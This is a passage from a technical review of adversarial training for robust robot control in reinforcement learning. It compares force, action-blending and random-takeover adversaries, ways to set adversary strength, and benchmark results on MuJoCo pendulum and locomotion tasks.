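This works directly if every equation contains a motor torque. A humanoid's trunk adds six equations, three for movement and three for rotation, that contain no joint motor torque, so errors in them can be unmatched. Cha and colleagues also train with separate forces on the body, which would cover some of these errors. Their torque perturbations come from neural networks with random weights, so no adversary chooses them to do harm.

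### The set of models behind the PR-MDP

For takeovers at random steps, the set of disturbances has an exact description. If the adversary follows a policy μ, the protagonist faces the transition model

P_μ(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α E over b from μ(s) of P(s′ | s, b).

The reward is mixed in the same way, with the same μ. Tessler and colleagues show that the PR-MDP is a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty set contains one such model for every possible policy μ. The set is convex. It is also rectangular, because μ's action in each state can be set independently of its actions in the others, so efficient methods can be used.

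The formula also excludes unmatched disturbances, because its second term contains only next states that some command could have produced.

The first term also rules out some matched disturbances. Under every model in the set, the normal response to action a has a probability of at least 1 − α. The heavier cart never responds normally while its motor is pushing, so in a deterministic simulator its probability of reaching the normal next state is 0. It is therefore outside the set for any α below 1, even though takeovers can match its average acceleration. The NR-MDP has no such restriction, since its adversary can shift the command at every step, though only by a limited amount.

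Lasting faults are missing as well, because independent takeovers rarely cover many steps in a row.

### Is a takeover like a push?

Tessler and colleagues associate their takeover rule with abrupt forces, such as someone suddenly pushing the robot, and their blending rule with a constant opposing force or a wrong mass. The blending association holds for matched errors in mass, within the range that α allows.

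A takeover is more like a corrupted command or a motor that briefly misfires than a push. Takeovers and pushes are both rare, sudden and possibly strong, but a push on a pole or on the side of a walking robot is usually unmatched. The motors also continue to carry out the protagonist's commands during a push, whereas a takeover discards them. Pushes tend to last longer, too. The controller in Lee and Lee's single-pendulum task issues a command every 0.04 seconds, so a push of 0.2 seconds would span five commands, while at α = 0.1 most takeovers last only one.

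Experiments don't support a neat division either. On Hopper, Tessler and colleagues found that the PR-MDP coped better with changed masses than the NR-MDP did, contrary to their own interpretation. Which one did better varied across the other tasks. On the single pendulum, Lee and Lee also found that the PR-MDP version did better with the worst combination of masses, while the NR-MDP version did better under a constant push. The constant-push result fits Tessler and colleagues' interpretation, but neither version balanced the undisturbed pendulum as well as ordinary training did.

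### Common faults compared

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) attributes errors in the executed action to noisy actuators, limited power and actuator failure, and adds that an attacker may manipulate the actuators of a machine already in use. It treats errors in the dynamics as a separate category, but the heavier cart shows that the two can overlap.

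The size of an error matters as well as its type. *Robust Robot Walker* (2024), a study of legged robots, randomises motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times its expected value. For motors that run both ways, an NR-MDP adversary with α = 0.05 can imitate a strength of 0.9 at every command, but a strength of 1.1 only at commands below a third of full power. The study also adds a load of up to 3 kilograms to the robot's body. The full load weighs about 29 newtons, so a force adversary limited to 5 newtons could imitate only a small part of it.

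With a delay, the motor executes an earlier command a′ in place of the current a. To imitate this, the NR-MDP adversary has to choose

b = (a′ − (1 − α)a) / α.

The adversary can imitate a delay only if commands change slowly. If the protagonist goes from zero to full power in one step and α is 0.1, the adversary would need a command nine times as strong as the motor allows. It would also have to know the earlier command, which the state doesn't normally include. Cha and colleagues instead simulate delay directly, by storing commands in a buffer and executing them late.

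| Disturbance | Force adversary | Action-perturbing adversary | Takeover adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak motor | Only if it can push where the motor acts | Yes, for losses up to 2α if the motor runs both ways | Only on average |
| Motor that briefly misfires | Only if it can push where the motor acts, and as hard | Only small errors | Yes |
| Delayed commands | Only if it can push where the motor acts and knows past commands | Only if commands change slowly | Only on isolated steps |
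| Sideways gust on a level drone | Yes, with a force on the body | No | No |
| Payload at a drone's centre | Yes, with a force at the centre | Yes, up to a limit set by α | Only on average |
| Payload at the tip of a pole | Yes, with a force at the tip | No | No |
| Hostile commands | Poorly | Yes, if the attacker makes small changes | Yes, if the attacker seizes control for single steps |

The entries for force adversaries assume a high enough force limit.

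### Access to the simulator or to the commands

A force adversary can imitate a wider range of disturbances only if the simulator lets it apply forces at the right points. Cheng and colleagues object that adversarial training and domain randomization often require tedious changes to the training environment that only a simulator allows. Domain randomization is also limited to the parameters the simulator makes available. For example, Cha and colleagues note that the softness of contacts often can't be changed during training. A force adversary can partly make up for this by pushing at the contact points.

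An adversary that alters actions or takes over control needs access only to the protagonist's commands. A short program between the policy and the simulator can blend those commands with the adversary's or replace them, even if the simulator's physics are inaccessible. The same program could in principle run on a physical robot, although harmful commands could damage it. When Cheng and colleagues ran tests on a real pendulum, they could weaken the motor by changing its input gain, but they had to attach masses of 90 to 450 grams to change the load and use a rubber band to apply an outside force.

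Tessler and colleagues consider it a major advantage that the designer only has to choose one number, α, instead of specifying a set of models or disturbances. They suggest that α could also vary with the state, to represent a motor that is more likely to fail in some positions than in others. They acknowledge that the method's simplicity also limits it, because it can't prepare a policy for every kind of worst-case disturbance. Lee and Lee likewise consider action-based adversaries better suited to uncertain actions than to persistent disturbances of the dynamics.

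Cheng and colleagues propose that robust training largely ignore matched disturbances, which should make the policy less cautious, and that their controller cancel those disturbances when the machine is in use. Training would still have to handle unmatched disturbances. Of the three kinds of adversary, only one that applies forces can produce these.

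## How strong should the adversary be, and how is training kept stable?

An adversary that imitates the right fault can still be useless for training if it is too weak or too strong. The protagonist learns little more from a weak adversary than it would from ordinary training. If the adversary is far too strong, every action ends in failure, so the rewards don't show which actions were better. A strong adversary can also produce an overly cautious policy that stays safe by barely attempting the task.

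*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a task that the adversary made unsolvable. The protagonist drives a simulated car that must merge from a ramp onto a highway, and the adversary sets how aggressively another car drives. After about 20 rounds, the adversary had learned to block the main lane before the protagonist could enter it. The protagonist's reward stayed at the lowest possible level for the rest of training, and its final policy was just to drive to the end of the ramp.

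A robust policy can be too cautious even when it is computed exactly. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a grid world with one rewarding square and several squares that end the run with a penalty. A standard robust planning method, which assumed the worst transitions in a fairly large uncertainty set, produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal altogether.

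More moderate settings also involve a compromise. The 2024 study *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* compares NR-MDP training at α = 0.01 and α = 0.2 on three MuJoCo tasks. The weak adversary left nominal performance almost unchanged, while the strong one reduced it considerably on Hopper and HalfCheetah. When the masses changed, the policies trained at 0.2 mostly kept a larger share of their nominal return, although this is easier when that return is lower. As α rose from 0 to 0.2, nominal performance generally fell, but not steadily, so a designer can't find the best value from a few trials.

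### What the designer can set

| Adversary | Setting | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Limit F on each force | Stronger pushes |
| Action-perturbing, blended | Share α | The adversary gains the part of the motor's range that the protagonist loses |
| Action-perturbing, additive | Radius ε | Larger changes, while the protagonist keeps its full range |
| Takeover at random steps | Probability α | More frequent takeovers, which also last longer |
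| Takeover on a schedule | Protagonist's steps m, adversary's steps n | A higher m makes takeovers rarer, and a higher n makes them longer |

A random takeover lasts 1/(1 − α) steps on average, or about 1.1 steps at α = 0.1. Its duration in seconds also depends on the length of a control step. If a controller issues commands twice as often and α stays the same, the protagonist loses control for the same share of the time, but in bursts half as long.

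How much harm an adversary does within its limits depends on its skill and the reward it is trained to maximize. Several of the remedies below change its skill or reward without changing its limits.

### Fixed limits

The simplest remedy is to cap the adversary's strength and tune the cap for each task, as both papers by Wu and colleagues still do. The training score is a poor guide for choosing the cap. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out that a high return may only mean that the adversary is weak, and a low return may only mean that the protagonist is weak. They chose their settings by testing policies on changed masses and frictions with no adversary, and kept a second group of changes for the final test. This procedure works for all three kinds of adversary, but the designer again has to list likely errors in the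 simulator, which adversarial training was supposed to make unnecessary.

Vinitsky and colleagues added the adversary's commands to the protagonist's after clipping each separately, at 1 for the protagonist and 0.25 for the adversary. This prevented the protagonist from blocking the adversary's commands by driving its motors at full power, as it can when the simulator clips the sum.

A penalty on disturbances can replace the cap on the adversary's strength. Morimoto and Doya penalized their adversary for each push, and Lee and Lee train theirs on the ratio of cost to disturbance.

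### An adversary that becomes more skilled

Quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), which Reddi and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the force limit fixed and makes the adversary choose badly at first. The adversary picks a force w in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(−Q(s, w) / τ),

where Q(s, w) is the protagonist's expected return after that force and τ is called the temperature. Suppose one push would leave the protagonist with a return of 8 and another with 10. At τ = 10, the adversary picks the more harmful push 55 per cent of the time, at τ = 1 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and at τ = 0.1 almost always. Economists call a player that usually but not always picks its best move boundedly rational. As τ approaches zero, the game becomes the ordinary one that RARL tries to solve.

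The training program draws τ from a probability distribution and updates this distribution after each round. It moves the distribution as close as it can to a target concentrated near zero, under two conditions:

1. The protagonist's average return must not fall below a floor that the designer sets.
2. The distribution must not change too much in one update.

On a hopping task, for example, the floor was a return of 5, and anything lower meant the policy had failed almost completely. The adversary improved while the protagonist's return stayed above the floor, and stopped improving or got worse when the return fell below it.

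Across 15 MuJoCo tasks, QARL scored 48.7 per cent higher than SAC without an adversary when masses, friction and other conditions changed, while RARL scored 10.1 per cent higher. QARL also scored 4.2 per cent higher than SAC on the performance measure on which RARL scored lower than SAC. In the maze with wind, QARL's policy still reached the goal when the wind was four times as strong as in training.

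Reddi and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of gradually raising the force limit, using the same kind of automatic rule. It did worse than SAC on both measures, by 3.3 per cent under changed conditions and by 14.7 per cent on performance. This is probably because a protagonist never meets a strong push while the limit is low, whereas an unskilled adversary makes strong but badly aimed pushes from the start. In the maze, however, raising the force limit was the only other method that sometimes reached the goal in stronger wind.

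QARL's adversary applies forces, but the method should also work for action perturbations and takeovers, because the temperature affects only how the adversary chooses its actions. A takeover adversary may need further limits early in training, because even random commands take control from the protagonist. RARARL delayed introducing its adversary for this reason.

### A budget that changes during training

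The adaptive method from the 2024 study, called A2P, changes α itself. It uses the blended rule and starts from α = 0.1. At each step it measures the distance d between the two players' commands and compares it with a running average d̄:

α ← α + c · sign(d̄ − d) · σ(|d̄ − d|),

where c is a step size and σ converts the gap into an amount of change. By this formula, α rises when the commands are closer together than usual and falls when they are further apart. The written explanation gives the opposite rule, that the attack should weaken when the commands are close.

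The tests covered Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with five training runs each. A2P stayed near the nominal performance of ordinary SAC, while a version with a fixed α fell below it. On grids of 121 combinations of mass and friction, A2P outperformed both SAC and the fixed-α version on all four bodies. It also outperformed a version that drew α at random.

A further test on Hopper casts some doubt on the explanation. The researchers varied the weight that the running average gives to the past. With a weight of 1, the average stays at its starting value of zero, so the formula can only lower α, and the adversary should soon fade out. This setting scored 2972 without an attack and 2566 under an attack on the observations. The best setting scored 3043 and 2621, with standard deviations of several hundred. On this task, an adversary that only weakened seems to have done about as well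 as one that adapted.

The distance between two commands is meaningful only if both players choose from the same set of commands. A2P could therefore adjust the probability of a takeover, but it would need a different measure for an adversary that applies forces to the body.

The 2025 study *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* has a rule without this restriction. It adjusts the probability q that a perturbation occurs:

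q ← q + η (R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁),

where R̄ₙ is a smoothed score from the nth evaluation and η is a step size. The program keeps q between 0 and 1. The changes add up, so until q reaches one of these limits it equals its starting value plus η times the protagonist's total improvement. If the protagonist gets worse, perturbations become rarer. The rule needs only a score, so a designer could use it to set how often any of the three adversaries acts.

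The study compared this rule with a steady increase in q that gave the same average exposure. After 3 million steps, the two were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, but the adaptive rule had higher nominal scores on all three robots: 97.5 against 76.5 on Hopper, 93.0 against 88.7 on HalfCheetah, and 130.8 against 123.7 on Ant. A score of 100 matches an expert policy. The advantage wasn't stable on Hopper, where the adaptive rule had trailed 75.0 to 86.8 after 2 million steps.

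### Keeping the task solvable

In a zero-sum game, an adversary gains nothing by leaving the protagonist a way to succeed. Huang and colleagues changed this by adding a second term to the adversary's objective:

β · (−J(π, μ)) + (1 − β) · V*(μ).

Here J(π, μ) is the protagonist's return, V*(μ) is the best return that any policy could get against the adversary μ, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the adversary can either block the road or drive aggressively. If it blocks the road, every driver gets 0. If it drives aggressively, the protagonist gets 2, but the best possible driver would get 10. With β = 1, the game is zero-sum and the adversary blocks the road. With β = 0.5, blocking is worth 0 to the adversary and driving aggressively is worth −1 + 5 = 4, so it drives aggressively. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find new situations that the protagonist handles badly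 but a better driver could handle well.

The training program estimates V* by training a third policy against the current adversary. The protagonist also learns differently. Huang and colleagues treat it as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other then responds. With θ for the protagonist's weights and φ for the adversary's, the protagonist follows the gradient

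dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ) ∂J/∂φ,

where φ* is the adversary's best response. The second term allows for how that response will change when the protagonist changes. Computing it takes a matrix of second derivatives whose size grows with the square of the number of weights, so a network with 10,000 weights needs 100 million entries unless the program approximates them.

On the highway, the protagonist trained with β = 0.5 learned to enter the middle lane and move straight on to the far lane, away from the other car. It did much better than the zero-sum version over a range of aggressiveness levels. In a second task, landing a spacecraft, the adversary chose how many steps to delay each command. Policies trained with β = 0.4 or 0.5 coped well with delays. The policy trained with β = 0 wasn't robust, and those trained with 0.6 or 1 were too cautious. With β kept at 0.5, training was also steadier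 with the gradient than with two simpler learning rules.

These adversaries set another car's behaviour or a delay, so they don't fit any of the three kinds. But the objective depends only on returns, so it would work with any of them. It does require training another policy.

RACER, which Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, changes the reward of a force adversary more cheaply. The adversary receives

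−(r + R(s)),

where r is the protagonist's reward and R(s) measures how close the robot is to losing control. For the walking robot, one part of R is max(0, 1.2 − h), where h is the height of the torso. If the torso sinks to 0.9, this part is 0.3, and the adversary loses 0.3 times a weight that the program learns. It loses this amount whether or not it is pushing at the time, so it has a reason to keep the robot out of such states.

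On the walking task, weakening the adversary in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than leaving its strength unchanged, and strengthening it there made training much less stable. RACER's policies also held up against new adversaries trained to defeat them, although one might expect a weaker adversary to give the protagonist less practice at recovering from near falls. The risk term depends only on the robot's state, so it would also apply to action perturbations and takeovers. For every robot, the designer has to choose which quantities indicate risk and set their thresholds.

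Schott and colleagues instead adjust the strength of the attack in each state, which they illustrate with a narrow bridge. A strong disturbance does little lasting harm on open ground, where the protagonist can recover, but it makes the bridge impossible to cross. The protagonist should learn to take another route if one exists. Otherwise, the disturbance has to be weak enough on the bridge for the protagonist to cross.

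Their rule is that an attack must leave at least a fraction ρ of the difference between the best and worst cases achievable:

Q_attacked(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + ρ [Q_nominal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)].

Each Q is the return of the best policy for that condition. If an action has a return of 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, ρ = 0.6 means that a suitable policy must still be able to achieve a return of 68. In practice, a critic estimates the return of a slowly updated copy of the protagonist at each of 40 attack strengths. The program finds the largest strength that satisfies the rule, then usually draws a strength at or below that limit.

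In the neural network experiments, the adversary attacked HalfCheetah's observations. Training with ρ from 0.3 to 0.7 gave policies that were robust to a wide range of attack strengths, and 0.6 did best. Policies trained at one fixed strength did well only near that strength. Drawing the strength at random during training gave broader protection, but the policy trained with ρ = 0.6 scored higher both with and without an attack. These results come from three training runs per setting on one robot.

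The method could scale a force limit, the α of a blend or the chance of a takeover, but Schott and colleagues left tests on the dynamics for future work. One drawback for physical disturbances is that the method protects the protagonist most where a full-strength gust would do the most damage, while real wind doesn't drop when a robot steps onto a bridge.

### Several adversaries at once

A protagonist can also become too specialised in resisting one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there, and it may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south. Choosing the wind's direction at random at each step doesn't solve the problem, because the gusts largely cancel over time and the robot never learns that a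 strong wind may blow from either side for a whole run.

Their method trains several adversaries from different random starting weights and draws one for each run. The protagonist learns from every run, while each adversary learns only from the runs it takes part in. No term in the objective forces the adversaries to differ, but if the protagonist specialises in resisting one of them, the others can earn more by attacking differently.

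One test paired each protagonist with adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists trained against a single adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others. Those trained against three did about equally well against all adversaries. The table gives the average return in the held-out tests, which changed the friction of different body parts and used no adversary.

| Body | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
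|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Adding adversaries helped a lot on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and negligibly on Ant. On Hopper, results improved up to three adversaries and then generally declined. The total number of simulator steps stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger group had less data to learn from, which may explain the decline. Domain randomization did best on Hopper and Ant but failed on HalfCheetah, where the policy gained performance at low friction but lost it over the rest of the range.

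These adversaries added changes to the protagonist's actions. The wind example applies at least as well to a force adversary, which could push steadily from one side. The case for a group is weaker with random takeovers. The PR-MDP always has a solution in which both players are deterministic, so in theory one adversary is enough. A group might still help when neural networks settle on a poor solution.

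### Steadier value estimates

Two recent methods improve the critics instead of changing the adversary's limits. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. The two estimates often differ under attack, and always using the lower one then makes the protagonist undervalue good actions.

In UACER, from December 2025, Wu and colleagues give each player five critics and use

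Q = (mean of the five estimates) + b · (their standard deviation),

with b = 0.85 e^(−3n/N) + 0.15 in round n of N. The weight b starts at 1, which favours actions whose value is still uncertain, and ends at about 0.19. To keep the critics from becoming too similar, they start from different weights and use a random mixture of activation functions, the simple functions that a network applies in each layer.

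Wu and colleagues offer a proof that the combined estimate converges to the true value as the constant 0.15 shrinks towards zero. The proof doesn't hold as written, because it treats the average of a few noisy estimates as exact. The case for UACER therefore rests on its experiments. Performance improved as the number of critics rose to about five, then levelled off or fell. Replacing the formula with the lowest of the five estimates hurt performance more than removing any other part.

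RACER keeps two critics and adds a penalty for disagreement to their training loss:

λ (q₀ − q₁)² / 4S,

where q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates and S is their average size. Wu and colleagues describe the penalty as approximately independent of the scale of the rewards. But if all rewards grow tenfold, the penalty also grows tenfold while the main loss grows a hundredfold, so λ may need retuning. The tuning results are also erratic. On all four tasks, λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01 did better than no penalty, while the value between them, 0.001, did worse.

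Both methods build on QARL and use the same force limits. The table shows average returns against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished protagonist.

| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 | 254 | 342 | 300 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 | 293 | 313 | 310 |
| Hopper-Hop | 14 | 9 | 97 | Not tested |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 | 145 | Not tested | 190 |
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 107 | 111 | 335 | Not tested |
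| Cartpole-Balance | 498 | 498 | Not tested | 499 |

UACER has the clearest gains, on Hopper-Hop and the pole swing-up task, where RARL and QARL varied widely between runs. RACER's paper doesn't compare RACER with UACER, but UACER's average is higher on both tasks they share. RACER's lead on Hopper-Stand is small compared with its standard deviation of 191, and all the methods do equally well on Cartpole-Balance. QARL is no better than RARL on most of these tasks, so its large advantage in the original tests may depend on the task or the set-up.

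Both changes affect only how the players estimate values, so they should also work with action perturbations and takeovers if the learning algorithm uses critics of this kind.

### Starting from a policy that already works

Training is also more stable if the protagonist can do the task before it meets an adversary. In the 2025 fine-tuning study, the policy trained for 5 million steps on recordings of an expert, then for 1 million steps with perturbations. Each perturbation multiplies the motor commands by fixed factors for a whole run. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, a motor could be up to 30 per cent weaker or stronger, and on Ant up to 50 per cent. A search algorithm finds the harmful factors beforehand, so no adversary learns during training, which removes a major source of instability. But the perturbations target the original policy's weaknesses and miss any that develop later.

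The table gives scores on the scale where 100 matches an expert. "From scratch" means adversarial training without the recordings.

| Robot | Test | Recordings only | From scratch | Fine-tuned, random | Fine-tuned, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Undisturbed | 111.1 | 80.9 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper | Adversarial | 13.7 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Undisturbed | 96.6 | 34.2 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
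| HalfCheetah | Adversarial | 12.1 | 27.6 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | Undisturbed | 119.9 | 34.4 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| Ant | Adversarial | −21.0 | 24.0 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

Adversarial fine-tuning gave the best protection on every robot. Its advantage over random perturbations was large on Hopper and Ant but small on HalfCheetah, and random perturbations gave a higher nominal score on every robot. The comparison with training from scratch is less fair because the fine-tuned policies had also learned from expert data.

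The same order of training would suit the other two adversaries, since pushing a protagonist that can already walk, or taking over its control, can make it perform worse. The search would be easiest to apply to forces that stay constant for a whole run. A takeover adversary needs a command for each state it meets, so a short list of fixed factors can't replace its policy.

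## Which choice has produced the more robust policies in direct comparisons?

None of the three adversaries has consistently produced the most robust policies. The most direct evidence comes from Lee and Lee, who in March 2026 trained policies against all three with one learning algorithm and gave them the same tests. Training against forces gave the best results of the three under strong pushes, and training against takeovers gave by far the best result under one severe change in mass. On the easier of the two tasks, ordinary training did about as well as any of them. Other comparisons and benchmarks leave out at least one kind of adversary.

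### How the 2026 study worked

Both tasks use a cart on a two-metre track. In InvertedPendulum, the cart carries one pole, and an episode lasts 100 steps even if the pole falls. In InvertedDoublePendulum, a second link is hinged to the top of the pole, and the episode ends with a penalty of 10 if the tip drops to a height of one metre. The penalty at each step is the squared angle of each link, plus small terms for the cart's distance from the centre and for motor use.

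Lee and Lee used DDPG and the same networks for every method, and trained 20 policies per method from different random starts for 100,000 steps each. They set the force adversary's limit separately for each task, letting it push sideways with at most 2.5 newtons on the single pole and 5 newtons on the upper link of the double pendulum. They didn't tune α, which was 0.1 on both tasks for both the takeover version (PR-MDP) and the blending version (NR-MDP).

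The tests were run without the adversaries. One applied a constant sideways push of up to 6 newtons to the pole, which the force adversary had also pushed in training. The other changed the masses and applied no push. The first test favours the force-trained policies, because the others had not been trained with pushes on the pole. No test altered the commands, which would have favoured the policies trained against the other two adversaries.

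### CoDRA, a force adversary with a different goal

Lee and Lee's own method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), also applies forces. RARL's adversary maximises the protagonist's total cost, so it gains from any extra force that does some harm. CoDRA's adversary maximises the cost per unit of squared force, J₁/J₂, where

J₁ = E[ c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + … ] and J₂ = E[ ‖w₀‖² + γ‖w₁‖² + γ²‖w₂‖² + … ].

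Here c is the cost of a step and w is the force. The ratio resembles the squared gain in H-infinity control, but it describes one pair of policies, not the worst case, so Lee and Lee claim no formal guarantee.

The gradient of a ratio is numerically unstable, so they work with its logarithm, ln J₁ − ln J₂. The players then move in these directions:

protagonist: −∇J₁ / J₁

adversary: ∇J₁ / J₁ − ∇J₂ / J₂.

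The protagonist's update has the same direction as under RARL but a different step size. The adversary pushes harder only if this raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the squared force. For example, a push that is 10 per cent stronger raises the squared force by 21 per cent, so the cost must rise by more than 21 per cent.

One critic estimates J₁ and another J₂. The program divides each critic's output by the size of its current average plus 1. With the added 1, the adversary roughly maximises (1 + J₁)/(1 + J₂). Without it, the adversary could make the ratio arbitrarily large by barely pushing, because J₁ is above zero even when the pendulum is undisturbed. Strong pushes work against the adversary's objective on the double pendulum, where a fall adds 10 to J₁ but a single step at the full 5 newtons adds 25 to J₂. The adversary gains from toppling the pendulum only if much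 weaker pushes are enough. CoDRA's protagonist has therefore probably trained against a gentler adversary than RARL's.

### Results on the single pendulum

The table gives the average cost, where lower is better. "Worst masses" is the least favourable of 15 combinations of cart and pole mass.

| Training | Undisturbed | Push of 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
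| Domain randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL (force) | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| PR-MDP (takeover) | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| NR-MDP (blending) | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| CoDRA (force) | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

RARL did better than the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP in the first two columns, but the PR-MDP was slightly ahead in the third. RARL did not clearly improve on ordinary DDPG. Domain randomization did best when masses were changed, as expected, since its training ranges covered all the masses in the test.

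The 20 runs of each method also varied a great deal. Under the push of 6, the standard deviation was 19.0 for RARL and 22.8 for CoDRA. If the other methods varied about as much, RARL's lead over the NR-MDP is less than one standard error, and its lead over the PR-MDP is a little more than two. A single failed run can also distort an average. A pole that falls early and stays down has a cost of about 150 per episode, so one such policy among 20 would add about 7.5 to the mean, which is nearly as much as the NR-MDP's entire undisturbed cost.

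None of the methods handled the push well. The lowest average cost was 28.5. If the pole has this task's usual mass of 4.9 kilograms, a controller could hold it steady for a total cost of about 1 by leaning it about 7 degrees into the push.

### Results on the double pendulum

On the harder task, CoDRA was clearly the best method in most tests. The table compares it with whichever other method had the lowest average cost. The last column, t, is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. Negative values favour CoDRA, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

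| Test | CoDRA | Best other method | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.08 | Random forces, 0.91 | −4.1 |
| Push of 2 | 0.62 | Random forces, 2.54 | −5.9 |
| Push of 4 | 2.63 | RARL, 5.13 | −6.8 |
| Push of 6 | 7.29 | RARL, 8.01 | −2.1 |
| Average over nine mass settings | 0.89 | Random forces, 1.28 | −1.3 |
| Lower link half as heavy, upper link twice as heavy | 6.17 | PR-MDP, 1.65 | +4.6 |

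Under a push of 4, CoDRA's policies fell in 8 per cent of episodes, while those of the main comparison methods fell in 54 to 100 per cent. Under a push of 6, the costs are closer together, partly because nearly every policy falls. A fall ends the episode, so the cost can't rise much above 10.

RARL had a lower cost than the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP under the two strongest pushes, which is consistent with its training, since that resembled the test. But in most of the other tests, the simpler method of training with random forces beat all three. CoDRA beat random forces under every push and in eight of the nine mass settings, although its lead over the whole mass grid could be due to chance.

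The order reversed in the ninth mass setting, which had a light lower link and a heavy upper one. The PR-MDP's cost was 1.65, while CoDRA's was 6.17 and RARL's was the highest at 6.75. Although this is only one setting in nine, the difference between the PR-MDP and RARL is unlikely to be due to chance, because the published spreads imply a t-statistic of at least 3.5.

The errors a takeover can imitate don't easily explain this result. How the two links respond to the cart depends on the ratio of their masses, and this setting changes that ratio fourfold. The error is therefore unmatched, so the protagonist can't have encountered it through the takeover adversary. Yet the PR-MDP's cost stayed nearly flat over the whole grid. Its policies may have learned to handle large swings from any cause by practicing recovery from sudden full-power commands, but Lee and Lee didn't test this.

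CoDRA's and RARL's adversaries pushed on the same link with the same limit, so the gap between their results shows that much can depend on choices other than the action space. Besides the adversary's goal, the training schedule also differed. RARL's players took turns learning in blocks of ten episodes, so its protagonist learned during only about half of the training, while CoDRA updated both players throughout. Some of CoDRA's advantage may come from this schedule.

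### Takeover against blending in 2019

Tessler and colleagues compared the PR-MDP with the NR-MDP when they introduced the two, but did not include a force adversary. They tuned both methods on Hopper, using five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, four ratios of protagonist to adversary updates, and three exploration schemes. They trained five policies for each combination and tested them without an adversary on masses not used in training.

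The takeover method (PR-MDP) performed best with α between 0.10 and 0.15, and worse at lower or higher values. The NR-MDP was often competitive, but its results followed no clear pattern as α changed. This gives the PR-MDP a practical advantage, because a designer can find a good α by trying a few values. The difference may also be due to the algorithm, which was designed for the PR-MDP.

The final settings for the PR-MDP and NR-MDP differed in more than the kind of adversary. Both used α = 0.1, but the PR-MDP updated the protagonist ten times for each adversary update and explored by adding noise to the network's weights. The NR-MDP updated the two equally often and added noise to the actions. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using takeover rather than blending.

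Tessler and colleagues then used these settings on other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. Both methods beat DDPG on most tasks, even without any disturbance, but neither consistently beat the other. On InvertedPendulum, the PR-MDP did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggested that the settings might not carry over from Hopper, or that an adversary with α = 0.1 might be too strong for a balancing task. Lee and Lee found the same weakness seven years later, again with DDPG and α = 0.1. Their result makes the failure more credible but does not rule out either explanation.

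When Tessler and colleagues left the adversary's actions out of the training data, the NR-MDP kept most of its gain, but the PR-MDP did not. This suggests that the NR-MDP's pessimistic objective acts as regularization, discouraging policies that depend on very precise actions. The PR-MDP's takeovers seem to help partly by making the protagonist explore. During tuning, the PR-MDP beat the best version of DDPG even with no exploration noise of its own. Some of its advantage on Hopper may come from more varied experience, which a designer could also provide in other ways.

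### What the benchmarks rank

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) scored RARL and the NR-MDP side by side in *RRLS*, the benchmark suite closest to this question, but left out the PR-MDP. They trained ten policies per method on five MuJoCo bodies for 5 million steps, then tested them over a grid of masses and, for some bodies, friction. The scores below are averages over the five bodies, on a scale where ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3, whose adversary chooses the physical parameters directly, scores 1.

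| Method | Worst point of the grid | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, no disturbance | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

RARL had a better worst case than the NR-MDP on all five bodies. Most of the NR-MDP's low average comes from its score of −2.22 on HumanoidStandup, a task where a humanoid has to rise from the floor and results varied widely between runs. Without that task, the NR-MDP's average would be −0.18 and RARL's 0.30. RARL improved the worst case but did worse than ordinary TD3 on average over the grid.

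Two gaps in the description weaken the comparison. Zouitine and colleagues don't state which α they used. They also don't make clear whether RARL's adversary applied forces or chose from the set of masses and frictions they had selected for the experiments. If it chose masses and frictions, RARL had trained on the same kind of changes it was tested on.

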